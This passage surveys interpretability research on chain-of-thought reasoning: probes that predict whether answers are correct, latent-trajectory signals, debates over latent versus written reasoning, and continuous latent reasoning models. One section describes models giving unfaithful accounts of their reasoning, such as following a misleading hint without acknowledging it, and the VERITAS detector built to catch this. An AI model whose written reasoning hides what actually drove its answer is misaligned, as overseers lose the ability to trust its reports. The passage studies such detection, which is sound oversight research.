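Some probes predict whether the model's answer will be right instead of what it will be. Afzal and colleagues trained small neural networks on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Half of the chains of thought in each dataset ended in a right answer, so guessing would score 50%. They compared the probes with BERT, an older language model that received only the text.

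| Model and problems | BERT, before writing | Probe, before writing | Probe, after the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral 7B, school | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

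Before the model starts writing, the probe leads BERT by only 1.6 to 7.3 points, and a stronger text classifier might close that gap. A probe can also predict success by recognising hard problems, even if the hidden state contains no trace of the answer. That would explain why the probe gained almost nothing from the whole chain on Llama's Olympiad problems.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers that models reach before they write "wait" or "alternatively" and try again are right. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 on the MATH benchmark and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Most of the probes' confidence scores were well calibrated, with errors of 0.10 or less. A probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56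 on logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general sign of correctness.

On MATH, the model stopped at the first answer the probe rated with at least 0.85 confidence. This saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers reached only about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% when using the probe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether their answers are correct but don't fully use this information.

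The probes in these studies read the last layer, so the results provide little evidence for reading intermediate layers, although they are often cited as support for it. Many of the probes were also linear, so a reader trained on the full set of logits could have done about as well. The results are good evidence for training a reader and for reading during the chain of thought.

### Agreement across layers, movement over time

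Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, had proposed a measure that does use depth and needs no training. They applied the logit lens at the answer token and counted how many layers gave the same prediction $\hat{y}$ as the last one:

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\bigr]$$

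Chains that led to wrong answers tended to have lower agreement. When the researchers sampled 40 chains per question and weighted each chain's vote by its agreement, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 4.9%, depending on the model. They first had to correct the lens, because the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B gave "True" more than 90% of the probability on one task regardless of the question. Writing a chain lowered agreement on average even though it improved accuracy, so agreement is useful for comparing chains but not for deciding whether to write one.

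Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, measured movement along the text instead. They cut each chain into $N$ segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each segment, which gives a path $\tilde{h}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{h}^{(N)}$ at every layer. With $u = \tilde{h}^{(N)} - \tilde{h}^{(1)}$ for the whole displacement and $v^{(n)} = \tilde{h}^{(n)} - \tilde{h}^{(n-1)}$ for one step, their three *Latent-Trajectory* signals are:

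$$\mathrm{Net} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v^{(n)}\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos\bigl(v^{(n)}, u\bigr)$$

They average each signal over all layers. Two invented paths with the same start and end show the difference:

| Path | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (2, 0) → (4, 0) | 1.33 | 4 | 1.0 |
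| (0, 0) → (0, 3) → (4, 0) | 1.33 | 8 | 0.4 |

Right answers tended to come from reasoning chains that moved further overall and more directly. Across three models with about 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks of science, mathematics and route planning, measures of this movement separated right from wrong answers with average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74. Measures of change between layers scored 0.58 and 0.67, and three measures of output confidence scored 0.44 to 0.59. Using the movement measures to select answers reduced token use by up to 70% compared with majority voting and raised accuracy by 2.6% on average.

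Chain length may explain part of this. Wrong chains are often longer, and all three signals depend on the number of segments. The cumulative signal adds up more steps in a longer chain, and the net signal is divided by $N$. The aligned signal falls with length. If the steps are equal in magnitude and at right angles to one another, the cosine between each step and the total is 0.5 for four steps and 0.25 for sixteen. The main comparison did not include length as a baseline.

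The output measures were also at a disadvantage because Vilas and colleagues added "Final Answer:" after the chain and used the probabilities of only one token. By that point the chain has often stated an answer, and the model can assign high probability to repeating it whether or not it is right. *U-Space*, which averaged the output's entropy over the text and compared chains of similar length, found no consistent advantage for hidden states.

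### Using a lens to check the text

A model may reach a right answer and still give a false account of how it did so. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to look for false accounts. In one of their datasets, every chain of thought follows a misleading hint to a wrong answer and counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. In the other four, experts judged whether the reasoning actually led to the answer.

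Their detector, VERITAS, divides each chain into five parts and compares the average hidden states of faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question. For each layer and part, it finds the lens directions closest to the difference between these averages, such as those for "provided" and "assess". A linear classifier then uses how strongly a new chain's hidden states point in these directions, and how this changes across layers and over the course of the chain. The table shows the average *balanced accuracy*, which is the mean of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains and would be 0.5 by chance.

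| Method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Forced early answers | 0.607 | 0.564 |
| Answer tracing, based on logits | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The judges had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the first row is a low standard for reading text. A more serious problem is that other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the chains, and the researchers then fed the finished text to Qwen and Llama to get the hidden states. Everything in those hidden states comes from the question, the text and the reading model's own knowledge. VERITAS may have found a very good way to read suspicious text, but these results can't show that it detects reasoning the original model left out. To show that, the researchers would have to read the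 original model's hidden states as it writes.

### Latent states, text or extra computation

The studies above differ on what a chain of thought is evidence of. Wang's position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes three hypotheses about what mainly carries the reasoning.

| Main carrier of the reasoning | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| The path of hidden states | The model commits to answers before or apart from the text, and editing hidden states changes the reasoning even where the text is incomplete |
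| The content of the written text | Changing a relevant step has the strongest effect, and commitment closely follows the text |
| Extra computation in sequence | Any equally large increase in computation gives most of the benefit, whatever form it takes |

Wang favours, as a default, the explanation that reasoning happens in the hidden states. The written text is often unfaithful, which counts against the explanation that reasoning happens in the text. Some tasks keep much of the benefit of a chain of thought when meaningless filler replaces its words, which supports the explanation that the chain helps by adding computation. But extra computation alone doesn't explain why particular hidden states predict correctness, or why editing particular features improves reasoning.

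Wang admits that most of this evidence is confounded. Asking for a chain changes the text and the amount of computation together, and many edits to hidden states lack a comparison with equal computation. Probes without a follow-up intervention count only as evidence of timing. The paper therefore proposes six conditions: a baseline, a change to the text's content, a text control of equal cost, an edit to the hidden states, a sham edit, and extra computation alone. Wang ran comparisons along these lines on three models, with these results on existing benchmarks:

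| Benchmark | Best approach | Lead at equal cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum, school mathematics | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine documents | Text | 2.3 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | Extra computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+, programming | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On GSM8K-Platinum, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting those hidden states while preserving the text. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more damage. Text was expected to matter more there because Wang had made success on HotpotQA depend on a written search plan.

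The results favored hidden states on only one of the four benchmarks, school mathematics, so the claim that hidden states are the default depends on treating that benchmark as the ordinary case and the other three as exceptions. The hypotheses are also hard to separate in principle, because text can affect an answer only by changing later hidden states. Wang accepts that the default would be in doubt if fair comparisons repeatedly found that editing text had stronger effects, or that extra computation alone produced the same gains.

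### When written steps do the work

The evidence that written steps contribute to a model's answer is strongest on problems the model can't solve at once. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on the last token before the chain of thought to predict the final answers of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were 0.988 to 1.000 on spotting anachronisms, where the chain helped little on average, and 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction, where it helped most. This pattern doesn't extend to individual models, since the one that gained most from the chain on logical deduction (65.4% to 89.6%) also had the highest probe AUROC on that task.

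Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states throughout the chain often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding random directions of the same size. In one case, the model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction can therefore influence both the answer and the text. But because the edit continued throughout the chain, the result doesn't show that the state before the chain had fixed the answer.

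The written text could also override an answer that was predictable before the chain began. Cox and colleagues found that replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But a false chain supporting the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how reliance on text changes with difficulty. They forced answers after different fractions $r$ of the chain. They also checked whether the right answer was already in the visible text, since the model could then simply copy it. If $a(r)$ is the accuracy and $g(r)$ is the share of right answers that the text already contained, their score for latent reasoning is:

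$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

On English school problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 0.52 over all cuts and a score of 0.38, so the model had not yet written the answer in nearly three quarters of the cases where its forced answer was correct. On AIME competition problems, the figures were 0.10 and 0.03, and the share was less than a third. A 32-billion-parameter model did better on both sets but showed the same contrast, with 0.75 and 0.53 on the school problems and 0.18 and 0.06 on AIME.

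Liu and colleagues suggest that on the school problems, the chain mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. Their curves only partly support this, because accuracy was about 0.2 in several languages without any chain and rose steadily as more of the chain became visible. Earlier steps can do necessary work before the final number appears, and the score counts that work as latent reasoning. For example, if a chain has calculated 30 and 40, the model may only need to add them to answer 70.

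### Reasoning without text

Coconut and CODI, two designs for *continuous latent reasoning*, let a model reason over several steps without writing them out. Instead of choosing a token at each step, the model feeds its last hidden state back as the next input. CODI first passes that state through a small neural network. After a fixed number of steps, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer. This removes the 17-bit limit of a written token but leaves no written reasoning to read.

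Developers train these models with written solutions. Coconut starts with a written chain and replaces its steps one at a time, while CODI learns to match the hidden states of a version that reasons in writing. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six latent steps.

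On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of these latent steps and gave almost the same answers when the researchers skipped them all. Coconut's developers had argued that it searches many paths in parallel on such puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training. On the puzzles, the advantage of latent reasoning over direct answers almost disappeared, which suggests that the advantage had come from the training.

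School mathematics did require latent steps. One problem asks how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers multiplied Coconut's latent states by the unembedding, the results 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order. Across the four models, they found a complete correct solution among the ten highest-ranked tokens for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared in at most 8%. However, the search could take starting numbers from the question. When it had to find those numbers in the latent states too, it found complete solutions for only 8% to 17% of the problems in three of the four models, because their states mostly contained results rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

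Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions they did not already know by proposing a calculation for each latent step and then changing one of its numbers in the question. For example, if there are 9 sudokus instead of 8, a state that holds their total time should change from 40 to 45. In Coconut on GPT-2, they confirmed a full solution this way for 67% of correct answers when all three changes to each step had to succeed, and for 93% when one was enough. This is good evidence that the states contain the results of particular calculations. It doesn't show that later steps use those results, because the researchers edited the question and not the states.

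This method decodes numbers by applying the ordinary unembedding to the last hidden state, so it in effect reads logits that the model never uses to choose a word. It works well here partly because the models learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that it may fail on models that learn latent reasoning with less guidance from language, whose intermediate states may not correspond to words or numbers.
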